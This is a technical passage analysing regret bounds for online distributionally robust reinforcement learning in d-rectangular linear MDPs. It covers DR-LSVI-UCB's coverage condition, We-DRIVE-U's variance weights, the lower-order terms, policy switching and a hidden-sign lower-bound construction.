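δ_h ≤ δ_{h+1} + ζ_{h+1} + 2Γ_h(s_h, a_h).

Given everything up to the action at step h, ζ_{h+1} has mean zero, and its absolute value is at most H. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far sums of such terms can be from zero, bounds the total over K episodes by H√(2HK log(3/p)) with probability at least 1 − p/3.

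### A bound the learner can compute

Dividing by K gives Liu and Xu's general theorem. Assume the d-rectangular linear model with TV balls, known rewards and a fail state. With λ = 1 and β as above, with probability at least 1 − p,

AveSubopt(K) ≤ √(2H³ log(3/p)/K) + (2β/K) Σ_k Σ_h Σ_i φ_i(s_h^k, a_h^k) √([(Λ_h^k)⁻¹]_ii).

The theorem requires no assumption about how well the policies explore. The first term is small. For H = 10 and p = 0.05, it is about 0.9 after 10,000 episodes and 0.09 after a million, on a scale from 0 to 10.

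The second term is the accumulated bonus, which Liu and Xu stress the learner can compute from the features it has visited. This is useful because the learner can't determine its robust regret from training returns.

The theorem is a weak numerical guarantee, though. It states that a suitable c exists but doesn't give its value, so calculating the bound requires tracing the constant through the proof. The bound is also very loose. If c = 1, d = 20, H = 10 and p = 0.05, and the features are one-hot and visited equally often, it falls below 1 only after about 40 billion episodes, or about 2 billion with β of order √d·H. The actual shortfall may be small much sooner than the theorem can guarantee.

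For some features, the bound never becomes small. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result about sums of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), guarantees that LSVI-UCB's bonuses shrink on average for any features. The robust bonuses have a different form, so the lemma doesn't apply to them. If every visited state-action pair has features (1/2, 1/2), for example, each bonus stays above 0.7β. An explicit rate therefore requires a further assumption about the features.

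## What must the features reveal, and what rate follows?

The general theorem for DR-LSVI-UCB gives a convergence rate only if the accumulated bonuses grow more slowly than K. Whether they do depends on the features the learner encounters in training.

### Why the elliptical potential lemma does not apply

Take any vectors φ_1, …, φ_K of length at most 1, and let Λ_k = I + Σ_{τ<k} φ_τ φ_τᵀ. The elliptical potential lemma states that

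Σ_k φ_kᵀ Λ_k⁻¹ φ_k ≤ 2d log(1 + K/d).

The proof uses the determinant of Λ_k. Each new vector φ_k multiplies it by 1 + φ_kᵀ Λ_k⁻¹ φ_k, and after K vectors it is at most (1 + K/d)^d, so most of these factors must be close to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, LSVI-UCB's bonuses at one step sum to at most β√(2dK log(1 + K/d)). Their average shrinks like √(d/K), up to logarithmic factors.

To compare this bonus with the robust one, let w_i be the i-th column of Λ^(−1/2). Then, leaving out β,

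√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) = ‖Σ_i φ_i w_i‖ and Σ_i φ_i √([Λ⁻¹]_ii) = Σ_i φ_i ‖w_i‖.

The ordinary bonus can be small because the vectors w_i can cancel one another. The robust bonus adds their lengths, which cannot cancel, so it is never smaller than the ordinary bonus.

In the earlier example, where the features always equal (1/2, 1/2), the cancellation becomes almost complete. After n visits, Λ has eigenvalue 1 + n/2 in the direction (1, 1), but its eigenvalue in the direction (1, −1) is still 1. The bonuses are

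1/√(n + 2) for LSVI-UCB and √((n + 4)/(2(n + 2))) for DR-LSVI-UCB,

again in units of β. Over 10,000 episodes, the ordinary bonuses at one step add up to about 198β and the robust ones to more than 7,000β.

### One-hot features escape the problem

If every state–action pair has its own feature, Λ is diagonal, and both bonuses equal β/√(N + 1) at a pair with N earlier visits. The bonuses from the first n visits to a pair add up to at most 2β√n. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives at most 2β√(SAK) per step. With β of order SAH, Liu and Xu obtain an average suboptimality of order

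√(H⁴S³A³/K)

up to logarithms, with no assumption about exploration. The fail state is still needed.

This equals LSVI-UCB's rate with d = SA, which Liu and Xu take as a sign that finite problems with TV sets may be no harder than ordinary ones. The match is weak evidence for that because both upper bounds are loose. OPROVI-TV, the algorithm described earlier for finitely many states, provides better evidence, since its bound is smaller by a factor of at least SA√H and matches the best ordinary rate as ρ tends to 0.

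### The coverage condition and the stated rate

For general features, Liu and Xu add an assumption. There must be a constant κ > 0 such that, for every policy π and every step h,

E_π[φ(s_h, a_h) φ(s_h, a_h)ᵀ] ⪰ κI,

where the expectation is over training episodes. In other words, the average of (xᵀφ)² is at least κ for every unit vector x, so no policy can avoid producing data in any direction of feature space. Under this feature-coverage condition, the average suboptimality is of order

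√(d²H⁴/(κ²K))

up to logarithms. The learner doesn't need to know κ, which appears in the bound but not in the algorithm.

The eigenvalues of the matrix add up to the average of ‖φ‖², which is at most 1, so κ can't exceed 1/d. If κ is of order 1/d, the rate becomes d²H²/√K. But κ must be somewhat smaller than 1/d in any problem where the choice of action matters. Equality would require one-hot features that occur equally often under every policy, and hence the same features for every action in any state the agent can reach. All actions there would then have the same rewards and transitions.

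The proof replaces each √([Λ⁻¹]_ii) by its largest possible value, 1/√λ_min(Λ), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Since the features sum to one, the whole robust bonus is then at most β/√λ_min(Λ). The coverage condition makes the expected Λ grow by at least κI per episode. A concentration inequality for random matrices limits how far the actual Λ can lag behind, so that with high probability

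λ_min(Λ_h^k) ≥ max{ κ(k − 1) + 1 − √(32k log(3dHK/p)), 1 }.

For small k, the square root exceeds the growth term and the bound is only 1. Once k reaches about 128 log(3dHK/p)/κ², the bound is at least κk/2. With d = 20, H = 10, p = 0.05, κ = 1/20 and K = 100 million, this takes about 1.4 million episodes.

### A tighter sum

To add up the bonuses, Liu and Xu apply Cauchy–Schwarz over the episodes:

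Σ_k 1/√λ_min(Λ_h^k) ≤ √K · √( Σ_k 1/λ_min(Λ_h^k) ).

The sum on the right is of order 1/κ², and almost all of it comes from the initial phase. Multiplying its square root by √K therefore makes that phase's contribution to the bound grow with K, even though the phase has a fixed length.

In their analysis of a later, variance-weighted algorithm, Liu and colleagues treat the early episodes separately and use λ_min ≥ κk/2 for the rest. The same step works in the original proof. The initial phase contributes at most a term of order 1/κ², and the later episodes contribute at most

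Σ_k √(2/(κk)) ≤ 2√(2K/κ).

With β of order dH, DR-LSVI-UCB's average suboptimality is therefore of order

dH²/√(κK) + dH²/(κ²K),

plus the small term of order √(H³/K) from the general theorem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term dominates once K exceeds 1/κ³. For κ of order 1/d, the rate is then d^{3/2}H²/√K, which is smaller than the published one by √d.

For large K and under Liu and Xu's own coverage condition, the direct sum removes their extra factor of √d relative to LSVI-UCB without changing the algorithm. The smaller β from the grid argument in the previous section removes another √d. The table shows the effect for the machine with d = 20, H = 10 and an average gap of 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

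| Order of β | How the proof adds up the bonuses | Rate for κ of order 1/d | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dH | Cauchy–Schwarz, as published | d²H²/√K | 1.6 billion |
| dH | directly | d^{3/2}H²/√K | 80 million |
| √d·H | directly | dH²/√K | 4 million |

The second row equals LSVI-UCB's rate, but LSVI-UCB achieves it for any features.

### Which problems satisfy the condition?

Some problems satisfy this condition. Suppose there are two factors, and each step presents one of two kinds of state with equal probability, whatever the agent did before. In the first kind, every action puts a weight of at least 0.8 on factor 1, and in the second, every action puts at least 0.8 on factor 2. Then κ = 0.18, and actions still matter because they can change the weights within those limits. Because both kinds of state keep appearing, the agent collects data on both factors without deliberately exploring.

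The condition fails if the starting state is fixed and d ≥ 2. A deterministic policy then always produces the same feature vector φ at step 1, so the expected matrix is φφᵀ, which has rank one and a smallest eigenvalue of 0. Restricting the condition to randomised policies wouldn't help, because DR-LSVI-UCB plays deterministic ones.

Liu and Xu's test problems violate this condition. One of them starts every episode in the same state, where only two of the four features are ever nonzero, so even a randomised policy fails the condition at step 1. In the option-pricing problem, every episode starts with a price between 95 and 105, where most of the 20 anchor prices have no weight. The theorem as stated does not allow for these missing factors, although they are harmless because a factor with no weight at any reachable state-action pair does not affect the robust value.

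Finite problems with one-hot features violate the condition whenever some state has more than one action. The expected matrix is then diagonal, with the probabilities of the state–action pairs as its entries. A deterministic policy gives probability 0 to every action it does not choose, so κ = 0. Yet DR-LSVI-UCB has a rate in the finite case without any coverage assumption, so the condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

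The fail state causes a further conflict. Its added feature is 0 in every other state, so coverage in that feature's direction requires every policy to be in the fail state with probability at least κ at every step. This includes the first step, so some episodes would have to start in the fail state.

This defect is easy to repair because the learner already knows where the added factor leads, so the condition need only cover the other d features. However, an agent that has failed produces no more data on those features. If a policy has failed by step h with probability f, κ for those features is at most (1 − f)/d. The condition therefore requires every policy to have a reasonable chance of surviving to the last step, and κ = 0 if some policy is certain to fail early.

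### What does optimism add when every policy explores?

Under the coverage condition, the learner can achieve the same rate without optimism. Suppose it drops the bonus and acts greedily on its estimates. After enough episodes under any policies, the error of each one-step backup is at most β/√λ_min(Λ) at all non-fail states and all actions simultaneously. A worst-case expectation cannot change by more than the largest change in the function inside it, so these errors at most add up over the steps. If ε is the largest of them, the estimated value function is within (H − 1)ε of both the optimal value function and the greedy policy's true robust value. The greedy policy's robust value is therefore at most 2(H − 1)ε below the optimum, the same bound as in the optimistic analysis.

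The learner could even run one arbitrary policy throughout, then compute a greedy policy from the data at the end. The problem therefore lacks the difficulty of exploration, which distinguishes online learning from learning with good data.

The fail state also matters less. The argument for the greedy learner compares functions at all states, so the worst case need not stay within the states visited in training. Without a fail state, the TV dual contains the minimum of the estimated value function. That function depends only on known features and fitted weights, so finding its minimum requires no further data, though it may take a great deal of computation. Full feature coverage thus removes the statistical problem of support shift, because what the learner has learned about the factors also applies to states it has never visited.

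Optimism still matters for the general theorem and for the finite case, where a greedy learner without a bonus can abandon a good action after a few unlucky outcomes. But the explicit rate for general features covers only problems in which the learner would gather enough data even without optimism.

### Two instances that training cannot distinguish

Liu and colleagues use the same condition, with κ = c/d for a constant c. They say they need it to derive their upper bound because the elliptical potential lemma is unavailable, and they leave open whether it can be relaxed. The published version of that work, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2026), states the same rate in its abstract without mentioning the condition, although the 2024 proof depends on it.

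Any algorithm needs some assumption of this kind, not just the proof. The following argument, which is not from the literature but which the reader can check by hand, shows this using the previous section's example of factors that produce the same data but different robust values.

An episode has three steps. From the start state, action a leads to state u and action b leads to state v. State v gives a reward of 0.275 and then leads to the fail state. State u gives no reward, and both of its actions have features (1/2, 1/2) over two factors. These factors can lead to the fail state or to a goal state, which gives a reward of 1 at the last step. Every other state–action pair has its own feature. The uncertainty level is 0.3. There are two versions of the problem.

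| | Instance A | Instance B |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 leads to | goal or failure, 1/2 each | goal |
| Factor 2 leads to | goal or failure, 1/2 each | failure |
| Nominal value of u | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Robust value of u | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Robust value of v | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Robust value of a at the start | 0.140 | 0.245 |
| Robust value of b at the start | 0.1925 | 0.1925 |

In instance A, the adversary can lower the probability of reaching the goal by 0.3 under both factors, but in instance B it can do so only under factor 1. The last two rows are 0.7 times the values of u and v because the adversary also moves 0.3 of the first transition's probability to the fail state.

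Action b is better by 0.0525 in instance A, and action a is better by the same amount in instance B. In training, however, u leads to the goal half the time in both instances, so the learner receives the same distribution of data and chooses a equally often in both. If it chooses a in a fraction x of episodes on average, its average suboptimality is 0.0525x in A and 0.0525(1 − x) in B. At least one of these is 0.026 or more, however long training lasts. By comparison, the best robust values are only 0.1925 and 0.245.

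The same construction works for every ρ between 0 and 1/2. If v gives a reward of 1/2 − 3ρ/4, the average suboptimality in one of the instances is at least ρ(1 − ρ)/8. At ρ = 0 this bound is zero, because u has value 0.5 in both instances. This explains how LSVI-UCB can learn with any features. The algorithm uses only the mean outcome at each pair, whereas the d-rectangular value also depends on how the outcomes are divided between the factors.

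This obstacle differs from support shift, because the problem has a fail state and the learner can visit u and v arbitrarily often. Bounding the supremal visitation ratio, the condition He and colleagues use for problems with finitely many states, would not help either. If the first transition also had a small chance of failure in training, that ratio would be finite, but the two instances would still produce identical data.

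A and B have the same nominal kernel. They differ only in how the model splits that kernel into factors, and so in which deployment environments belong to the uncertainty set. The worst case over a d-rectangular set can therefore depend on something the training environment does not determine. The difficulty disappears if the designer chooses the factors, but the online theory treats them as unknown. It would also not arise with a TV ball around each whole transition distribution, since u would have value 0.2 in both instances.

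### How much coverage is enough?

In the example, no policy can reach features that separate the two factors. This is an extreme violation of the coverage condition, so the example doesn't show that every policy must reach such features. A weaker condition would require that, for each factor that affects the comparison of policies, some policy can collect the data needed to estimate it. One-hot features satisfy this condition because choosing a reachable pair reveals its factor directly.

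Under this weaker condition, an algorithm would have to seek out the missing data, and DR-LSVI-UCB may not. Suppose that in instance A, one of the two actions at u has features (1, 0) instead. Trying it repeatedly would reveal factor 1 and, combined with the earlier data, factor 2. But if the learner has only used the other action, the two robust bonuses at u are equal, at about 0.71β. With β as large as the theorem requires, both estimated values are capped at the upper limit of 2. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the uninformative action, it never tries the informative one. The estimate for u stays at 2 while the estimate for v falls towards 0.275, so the learner goes to u in almost every episode and loses 0.0525 each time.

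Breaking ties at random would solve this case, but the example shows where the usual argument for optimism fails. An optimistic choice may turn out badly without producing data that lower the estimate. An algorithm could instead first try to reach as many feature directions as possible, and then optimise the robust value.

### Comparison with learning from a fixed dataset

Weighted sums of diagonal entries like those in the online bound also appear in the offline proofs of Ma and colleagues and of Blanchet and colleagues. Liu and Xu note that strong coverage assumptions keep these sums out of the final rates.

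Flaws in Ma and colleagues' proofs leave their rates in doubt, so Blanchet and colleagues' rates are the better comparison. When Blanchet and colleagues' coverage constant is of order 1, their rate for TV sets is d²H²/√K, the same as the published rate of DR-LSVI-UCB for κ of order 1/d. Liu and Xu's later offline algorithm, VA-DRPVI, also relies on coverage assumptions. According to Liu and colleagues, its rate is dH·min{1/ρ, H}/√K, which is smaller than the published online rate by a factor of at least d. They took this gap as a sign that the online rate was far from optimal. For small ρ, the tighter sum and the smaller β together close the gap under the coverage condition.

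Liu and Xu object that nobody can check offline coverage assumptions. The same objection applies to their explicit rate, though not to their general theorem, because the rate depends on κ, a minimum over all policies in an environment the learner does not yet know.

Liu and colleagues describe the κ condition as an online version of full coverage in offline learning, where the data must cover what any policy would encounter. The online condition is stricter in one respect, because it implies that every policy produces data in all feature directions. A learner that meets it could give the data from any policy to an offline algorithm. An offline learner needs only one good dataset, and in a small finite problem, a policy that chooses actions at random can often supply one even though κ = 0.

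During training, the online learner can check whether its data are growing in every direction by computing λ_min(Λ_h) at each step, which does not require knowing κ. An offline learner can compute the same number but cannot collect the missing data. DR-LSVI-UCB does not use this number to choose its policies, although an algorithm designed for the weaker condition could.

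## How do variance weights improve the bound?

DR-LSVI-UCB sets its bonuses as if the value of the next state could lie anywhere between 0 and H, but robust values often vary much less. We-DRIVE-U, which Liu and colleagues presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, estimates how much they vary and scales its bonuses to match. LSVI-UCB++, by He and colleagues, does the same in the non-robust problem. Liu and Xu extended the idea to d-rectangular sets with VA-DRPVI, an algorithm for fixed datasets. Wang, Shi and Chi independently developed a variance-weighted offline method in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

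### Robust values have a smaller range

Let M_h be the largest value of V_h^{π,ρ} over all states, for any policy π, and suppose there is a fail state worth 0. The adversary can take a fraction ρ of every probability in a factor distribution and move it to the fail state, which changes the distribution by at most ρ in TV distance. The expected next value is then at most (1 − ρ)M_{h+1}. Since no reward exceeds 1,

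M_h ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ)M_{h+1}.

Working backwards from M_{H+1} = 0 gives

M_h ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ) + … + (1 − ρ)^{H−h} = (1 − (1 − ρ)^{H−h+1})/ρ,

which is at most min{1/ρ, H}. Liu and Xu call this range shrinkage. With H = 20 and ρ = 0.2, robust values are at most 5 (more exactly 4.94), whereas ordinary values can reach 20. OPROVI-TV caps its estimates at the same limit.

Without a fail state, the adversary moves the probability to the worst state instead. If m_h is the smallest value at step h, the inequality becomes M_h ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ)M_{h+1} + ρm_{h+1}. Rewards are non-negative, so m_h ≥ m_{h+1}, and subtracting gives

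M_h − m_h ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ)(M_{h+1} − m_{h+1}).

The range therefore obeys the same limit, even if the values themselves are large.

The argument depends on the TV ball. Suppose a good state gives reward 1 at every step and always leads back to itself in training. A KL or chi-square adversary cannot move the agent to another state, so the good state has value H at any radius. If there is also a fail state, the value function has range H.

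A quantity confined to an interval of length R has a standard deviation of at most R/2. In the example with H = 20, the next value therefore has a standard deviation of at most 2.5, compared with at most 10 in the ordinary problem.

### What the weights do

Ordinary least squares weights every observation equally, which wastes information when some are noisier than others. If two independent measurements of the same quantity have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their plain average has a variance of 6.5, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the first measurement alone. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance reduces the variance of the average to 0.96.

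We-DRIVE-U attaches to each observation a number σ̄_τ, meant to be at least the standard deviation of the next value. The regression becomes

ẑ(α) = W_h⁻¹ Σ_τ φ_τ min(V̂_{h+1}(s′_τ), α)/σ̄_τ², with W_h = λI + Σ_τ φ_τ φ_τᵀ/σ̄_τ² and λ = 1/H².

The same weight works for every truncation level α, because capping a random quantity never increases its variance. The learner then maximises ẑ_i(α) − ρα over α for each factor i, as DR-LSVI-UCB does, and adds the bonus β Σ_i φ_i(s, a) √([W_h⁻¹]_ii).

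Dividing by σ̄_τ scales the noise to a variance of at most about 1, so β no longer needs a factor of H and is only of order √d. The bonus then depends on the noise level through W_h. If every σ̄_τ equals σ, then W_h is roughly Λ_h/σ², and the bonus is proportional to σ instead of H. Weighting therefore helps even when all observations are equally noisy and get equal weight.

### One episode of We-DRIVE-U

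1. Check whether the determinant of W_h has at least doubled at any step h since the last update. If not, keep the current policy and go to line 4.
2. Otherwise, work backwards from step H. Compute ν̂ by weighted regression on V̂_{h+1}, and set Q̂_h to the smallest of three numbers: r_h + ⟨φ, ν̂⟩ plus the bonus, the previous Q̂_h, and H − h + 1.
3. Compute a pessimistic estimate in the same pass. Regress on V̌_{h+1}, subtract a penalty, and set Q̌_h to the largest of the result, the previous Q̌_h and 0. Both estimates are 0 at the fail state.
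4. Play the action with the largest Q̂_h at each state. After each step, compute σ̄ for the pair just visited and add the observation to W_h.

The penalty in line 3 has the same form as the bonus, but its multiplier is of order √(d³H³) instead of √d. The algorithm never uses the pessimistic estimates to choose actions. With high probability, V̌_h ≤ V_h^{⋆,ρ} ≤ V̂_h, so V̂_h exceeds the optimal robust value by at most the gap between the two estimates.

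### From value estimates to weights

To estimate the variance of the next state's value, the learner needs the expectations of that value and of its square. Both are linear in the features under the nominal kernel, so the learner fits them by two unweighted regressions, one on V̂_{h+1}(s′) and one on V̂_{h+1}(s′)². If the next state's value is 4 or 2 with equal probability, these estimates approach 3 and 10, which gives a variance of 10 − 3² = 1. The learner only needs the expectations at the state-action pair it has visited, so it does not have to estimate each factor separately, and the ordinary quantity √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) measures the error.

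The algorithm then adds safety margins:

σ² = estimated variance + E + d³H·D + 1/2.

The margin E covers the error from estimating the variance of V̂ by regression. The margin D covers the difference between V̂ and the optimal robust value function, which the learner bounds using the gap between its optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Both margins shrink as the learner collects more data.

The factor d³H comes from the proof. To avoid the larger β in DR-LSVI-UCB's published analysis, Liu and colleagues split the truncated V̂ into the truncated optimal value function and a remainder. The optimal value function does not depend on the data, so its noise contributes only √d. Bounding the noise from the remainder, which depends on the data, requires a grid of functions whose log size is of order d³H. Multiplying D by d³H makes the remainder's weighted variance at most of order 1/(d³H), which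 cancels the d³H from the grid.

This works only if the margins remain valid, because the learner fixes σ̄_τ when it records an observation but reuses that observation with every later V̂. Since Q̂ can only fall and Q̌ can only rise, the gap between them at the time of recording bounds every later gap.

Keeping the smallest of all past estimates makes V̂ more complicated, because V̂ then combines one function for each update. Updating rarely limits the number of functions to about dH log K. If the learner updated in every episode, the grid would have to cover combinations of up to K functions, and β would grow with K.

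### Why the floor is 1

The final weight uses

σ̄ = max{ σ, 1, √(2d³H²) · (φᵀW⁻¹φ)^{1/4} }.

The last entry reduces the weight of observations in directions with little data, so that no single observation has much influence on the regression. The inequality behind β depends mainly on the variance of the noise, rather than its range, only if this condition holds.

The middle entry is the floor, which is H in LSVI-UCB++, according to Liu and colleagues. In the robust problem, a floor of H would cancel the benefit of range shrinkage. With H = 10, a standard deviation can't exceed 5, so once the margins were small, every observation would get the same weight of 1/100 and the bonus would again be proportional to H. When ρ is a constant, robust values have standard deviations of order 1, so the floor must also be of order 1. VA-DRPVI likewise replaces any variance below 1 with 1. Without a floor,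 observations with a variance estimate near 0 could dominate the regression.

### The rate, and where the savings come from

Liu and colleagues first prove a general bound, which, like that for DR-LSVI-UCB, adds up the learner's own bonuses and needs no coverage condition. They then assume feature coverage with κ of order 1/d. With a fail state and TV balls, the average suboptimality is, with high probability and up to logarithms, of order

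(dH·min{1/ρ, H} + H^{3/2})/√K + d¹⁵H¹³/K.

The H^{3/2} term comes from the randomness of the transitions and is no larger than the preceding term if d ≥ √H. For very large K, the rate is therefore dH·min{1/ρ, H}/√K, compared with the d²H²/√K that Liu and Xu published for DR-LSVI-UCB. The table splits the improvement into three parts and shows their size for d = 20, H = 10 and ρ = 0.2.

| Part of the bound | DR-LSVI-UCB, as published | We-DRIVE-U | Saving in the example |
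|---|---|---|---|
| β, apart from the scale of the noise | d | √d | 4.5 |
| Sum of the bonuses over episodes | d | √d | 4.5 |
| Scale of the noise | H | min{1/ρ, H} | 2 |

Together, these improvements reduce the leading term by a factor of 40, so the number of episodes needed for a given average gap falls by a factor of 40², or 1,600. But the improvements in the first two rows do not require a new algorithm. As the previous two sections showed, a smaller grid and a direct sum over episodes improve DR-LSVI-UCB's bound by the same two factors of √d. Only the last row depends on the range of robust values, and it gives no improvement when ρ ≤ 1/H.

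Even the last row does not require variance weights. The following argument is not from the literature, but it uses only steps already given. Suppose DR-LSVI-UCB cuts off its estimates at (1 − (1 − ρ)^{H−h+1})/ρ instead of H − h + 1. No true robust value exceeds this limit if there is a fail state, so the estimates remain optimistic. Every regression target now lies between 0 and min{1/ρ, H}, so β can be of order √d·min{1/ρ, H}. Under the same coverage condition, the direct sum gives

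dH·min{1/ρ, H}/√K + d²·min{1/ρ, H}/K,

up to logarithms. The leading term is the same as We-DRIVE-U's.

Variance weights can give a tighter bound than a cap when the true variance is well below what the range allows. For large K, σ̄² is at most about twice the larger of 1 and the true variance. With H = 20 and ρ = 0.01, min{1/ρ, H} is 20, but if the value at the next state always has a standard deviation below 1, We-DRIVE-U's leading term is of order dH/√K instead of 20dH/√K. The explicit rate does not show this advantage because its proof replaces the variance at every step with the largest variance the range allows.

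The same step is why We-DRIVE-U does not reach the benchmark for non-robust MDPs as ρ tends to 0. Its leading term becomes dH²/√K, while LSVI-UCB++ achieves dH^{3/2}/√K because its analysis adds up the variances over an episode, and their total is much smaller than H times the largest possible variance.

As with OPROVI-TV, a larger ρ lowers both the bound and the robust values. Dividing the leading term by min{1/ρ, H} leaves dH/√K, so the guarantee does not improve relative to the largest possible robust value.

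### A very large lower-order term

The last term in the theorem, d¹⁵H¹³/K, vanishes faster than the others as K grows, so statements of the rate usually omit it. It falls below the leading term only when

√K > d¹⁴H¹²/min{1/ρ, H},

ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = H = 10 and ρ = 1, this requires K to exceed about 10⁵². With ρ = 0.1 it is still 10⁵⁰. The case ρ = 1 doesn't even involve any learning, because the adversary can always send the agent to the fail state and the best policy simply maximises the known immediate reward.

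Up to that point, the theorem's bound is weaker than its leading term suggests, and for most of that range it is vacuous. With d = H = 10 and ρ = 1, no policy can be suboptimal by more than 1, but the bound's last term exceeds 1 until K reaches 10²⁸. Running that many episodes at a billion per second would take about 300 billion years. Even for d = 4 and H = 3, d¹⁵H¹³ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵.

The term arises because the weights take time to settle. The proof uses the maximum loss of H for each of roughly the first d¹⁵H¹² episodes, and the variance bound only afterwards. For σ̄ to approach the true standard deviation, the margin d³H·D must become small. D shrinks like 1/√k after k episodes, so the required number of episodes scales with the square of every factor multiplying D. The proof must also allow for σ̄ as high as 2√(d³H³), the largest value the algorithm could assign, which contributes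 another d³H³.

We-DRIVE-U may need fewer episodes than this upper bound suggests, but the margins do slow the algorithm if a user sets them as the theory prescribes. With d = H = 10, D stays at its cap of H² = 100 while the optimistic and pessimistic estimates are far apart, so σ² is at least a million and each observation has a weight of at most 10⁻⁶. If the features are one-hot, 10,000 visits to a state-action pair then add at most 0.01 to its entry in W_h, which starts at λ = 0.01, so the bonus shrinks by a factor of at most √2.

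For a fixed problem, the asymptotic rate means that the bound eventually halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. Theorists can also use the rate to compare the algorithm with lower bounds, as the next section does. But a user can't use it to decide how many episodes to run, or to determine whether We-DRIVE-U beats DR-LSVI-UCB after a million. DR-LSVI-UCB has the better guarantee for any feasible K. With d = H = 10, We-DRIVE-U's full bound becomes smaller only at around 10⁴⁸ episodes. The capped version of DR-LSVI-UCB has the same leading term without this delay, so the delay is not necessary to achieve the rate.

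The d¹⁵H¹³/K term is from the 2024 version of the theorem. The abstract of the published version gives only the leading term, but it states the same bounds on policy switches and calls to the dual maximisation.

### Few policy switches

We-DRIVE-U updates its policy only when some determinant has doubled. The determinant of W_h measures how much weighted data the learner has across all feature directions. It starts at λ^d and can't exceed (λ + K)^d, so with λ = 1/H² it can double at most d log₂(1 + H²K) times. Over all H steps, the number of policy switches is at most

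dH·log(1 + H²K),

with the logarithm to base 2. For d = 20, H = 10 and a million episodes, this is about 5,300, while DR-LSVI-UCB may switch after every episode.

Delaying the update affects only the constant in the bound, because a bonus based on the old W_h is at most √2 times what the current data would give as long as the determinant has not doubled.

The algorithm also makes fewer calls to the dual maximisation. Liu and colleagues bound the number of calls by 2d²H·log(1 + H²K), counting 2d calls per update, one optimistic and one pessimistic for each factor. Like their count for DR-LSVI-UCB, this omits a factor of H − 1 for the steps. With that factor, the example needs up to 1.9 million calls, compared with 180 million for DR-LSVI-UCB. With only 10,000 episodes, the guaranteed reduction is small, because the bound still allows about 4,000 updates. The reduction grows with K. Since V̂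 does not change between updates, the learner can also add new observations without revisiting all the old ones, so its total running time grows almost in proportion to K rather than to K².

Liu and colleagues describe We-DRIVE-U as the first rare-switching algorithm for distributionally robust reinforcement learning, and recommend it where changing the policy is costly or risky. For example, a hospital might need approval for each new treatment protocol, and an engineer might have to test each new robot controller before running it. These difficulties arise when the training environment is physical, whereas a switch in a computer simulation takes only computing time.

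## What is the best rate any algorithm could reach?

Liu and colleagues accompany We-DRIVE-U with a lower bound, the first for online learning in d-rectangular linear problems. For ρ up to 3/4, H at least 6 and K at least 9d²H/32, they state that every algorithm has, on some problem, an expected average suboptimality of at least order

d√H·min{1/ρ, H}/√K.

This lower bound is smaller than We-DRIVE-U's upper bound for large K by a factor of √H. The hard problems used to prove it nearly establish the rate when ρ is small, but not when ρ stays constant as H grows.

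### A chain of hidden signs

The construction adapts the one that Zhou and colleagues used in 2021 for ordinary linear processes. An episode starts in state x₁ and moves along a chain x₁, x₂, … that gives no reward. At each step the agent may jump to a goal state, where it earns a reward of 1 per step and which it never leaves in training. If it never jumps, it ends in the fail state x_H, which is absorbing and gives no reward.

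An action is a list of d signs, a₁, …, a_d, each +1 or −1. The chance of jumping to the goal at step h is

δ + Σ_i ξ_{h,i} a_i, with δ = 1/H,

where each ξ_{h,i} is either Δ or −Δ. The best action matches all d hidden signs. With d = 20, H = 10 and K = 10,000, the proof sets Δ to about 0.00056, so the best action reaches the goal with probability 0.111 and the worst with probability 0.089.

The proof makes Δ smaller as K grows, so K episodes are never enough to learn the signs reliably. In the example, K = 10,000 tries at the first step produce about 1,000 jumps, with a standard deviation of about 30. Flipping one hidden sign changes the expected number by only 11, so after all K episodes a learner would still guess a given sign wrong about 43% of the time. In general, the proof sets Δ = √(δ/K)/(4√2), so that flipping a sign shifts the expected number of jumps by about a third of a standard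 deviation for every K. The condition K ≥ 9d²H/32 ensures that the d effects add up to at most δ/3, which keeps the probabilities valid.

Each wrong sign lowers the chance of reaching the goal by 2Δ. There are d signs at each step, and the proof uses the losses from the first H/2 steps. If reaching the goal is worth about min{1/ρ, H}, the total loss is of order ΔdH·min{1/ρ, H}, which is the stated bound.

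The uncertainty level ρ affects only the value of the goal. The adversary can send the agent from the goal to the fail state with probability ρ at every step, so range shrinkage limits the goal's value. The agent trains under the nominal kernel, which does not depend on ρ, so the signs are as hard to learn as in the ordinary problem.

### The gap and the conjecture

Liu and colleagues compare the two bounds at both ends of the range of ρ and conjecture what the best possible rate is.

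| | ρ of order 1/H | Constant ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, We-DRIVE-U | dH²/√K | dH/√K |
| Lower bound, as stated | dH^{3/2}/√K | d√H/√K |
| Conjectured best rate | dH^{3/2}/√K | dH/√K |

So they expect a better analysis to lower the upper bound when ρ is of order 1/H, and a harder family of problems to raise the lower bound when ρ is constant.

The first half of the conjecture relies on total variance. In an ordinary process, the variances along an episode add up to the variance of its total reward, which is at most H². LSVI-UCB++ uses this fact to save a factor of √H. Lu and colleagues use a similar law for robust problems with finitely many states. By analogy, Liu and colleagues expect a total variance of order H·min{1/ρ, H} in the linear case, which would reduce the upper bound to dH·√min{1/ρ, H}/√K.

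They report "essential difficulties" in connecting the robust bonuses to this total. For ordinary bonuses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the variances from a factor that the elliptical potential lemma bounds, but that lemma does not cover the robust bonus. The existing proof instead uses the smallest eigenvalue of W_h. That eigenvalue depends on the noise at all the pairs visited at step h, so the proof has to assume the largest variance everywhere.

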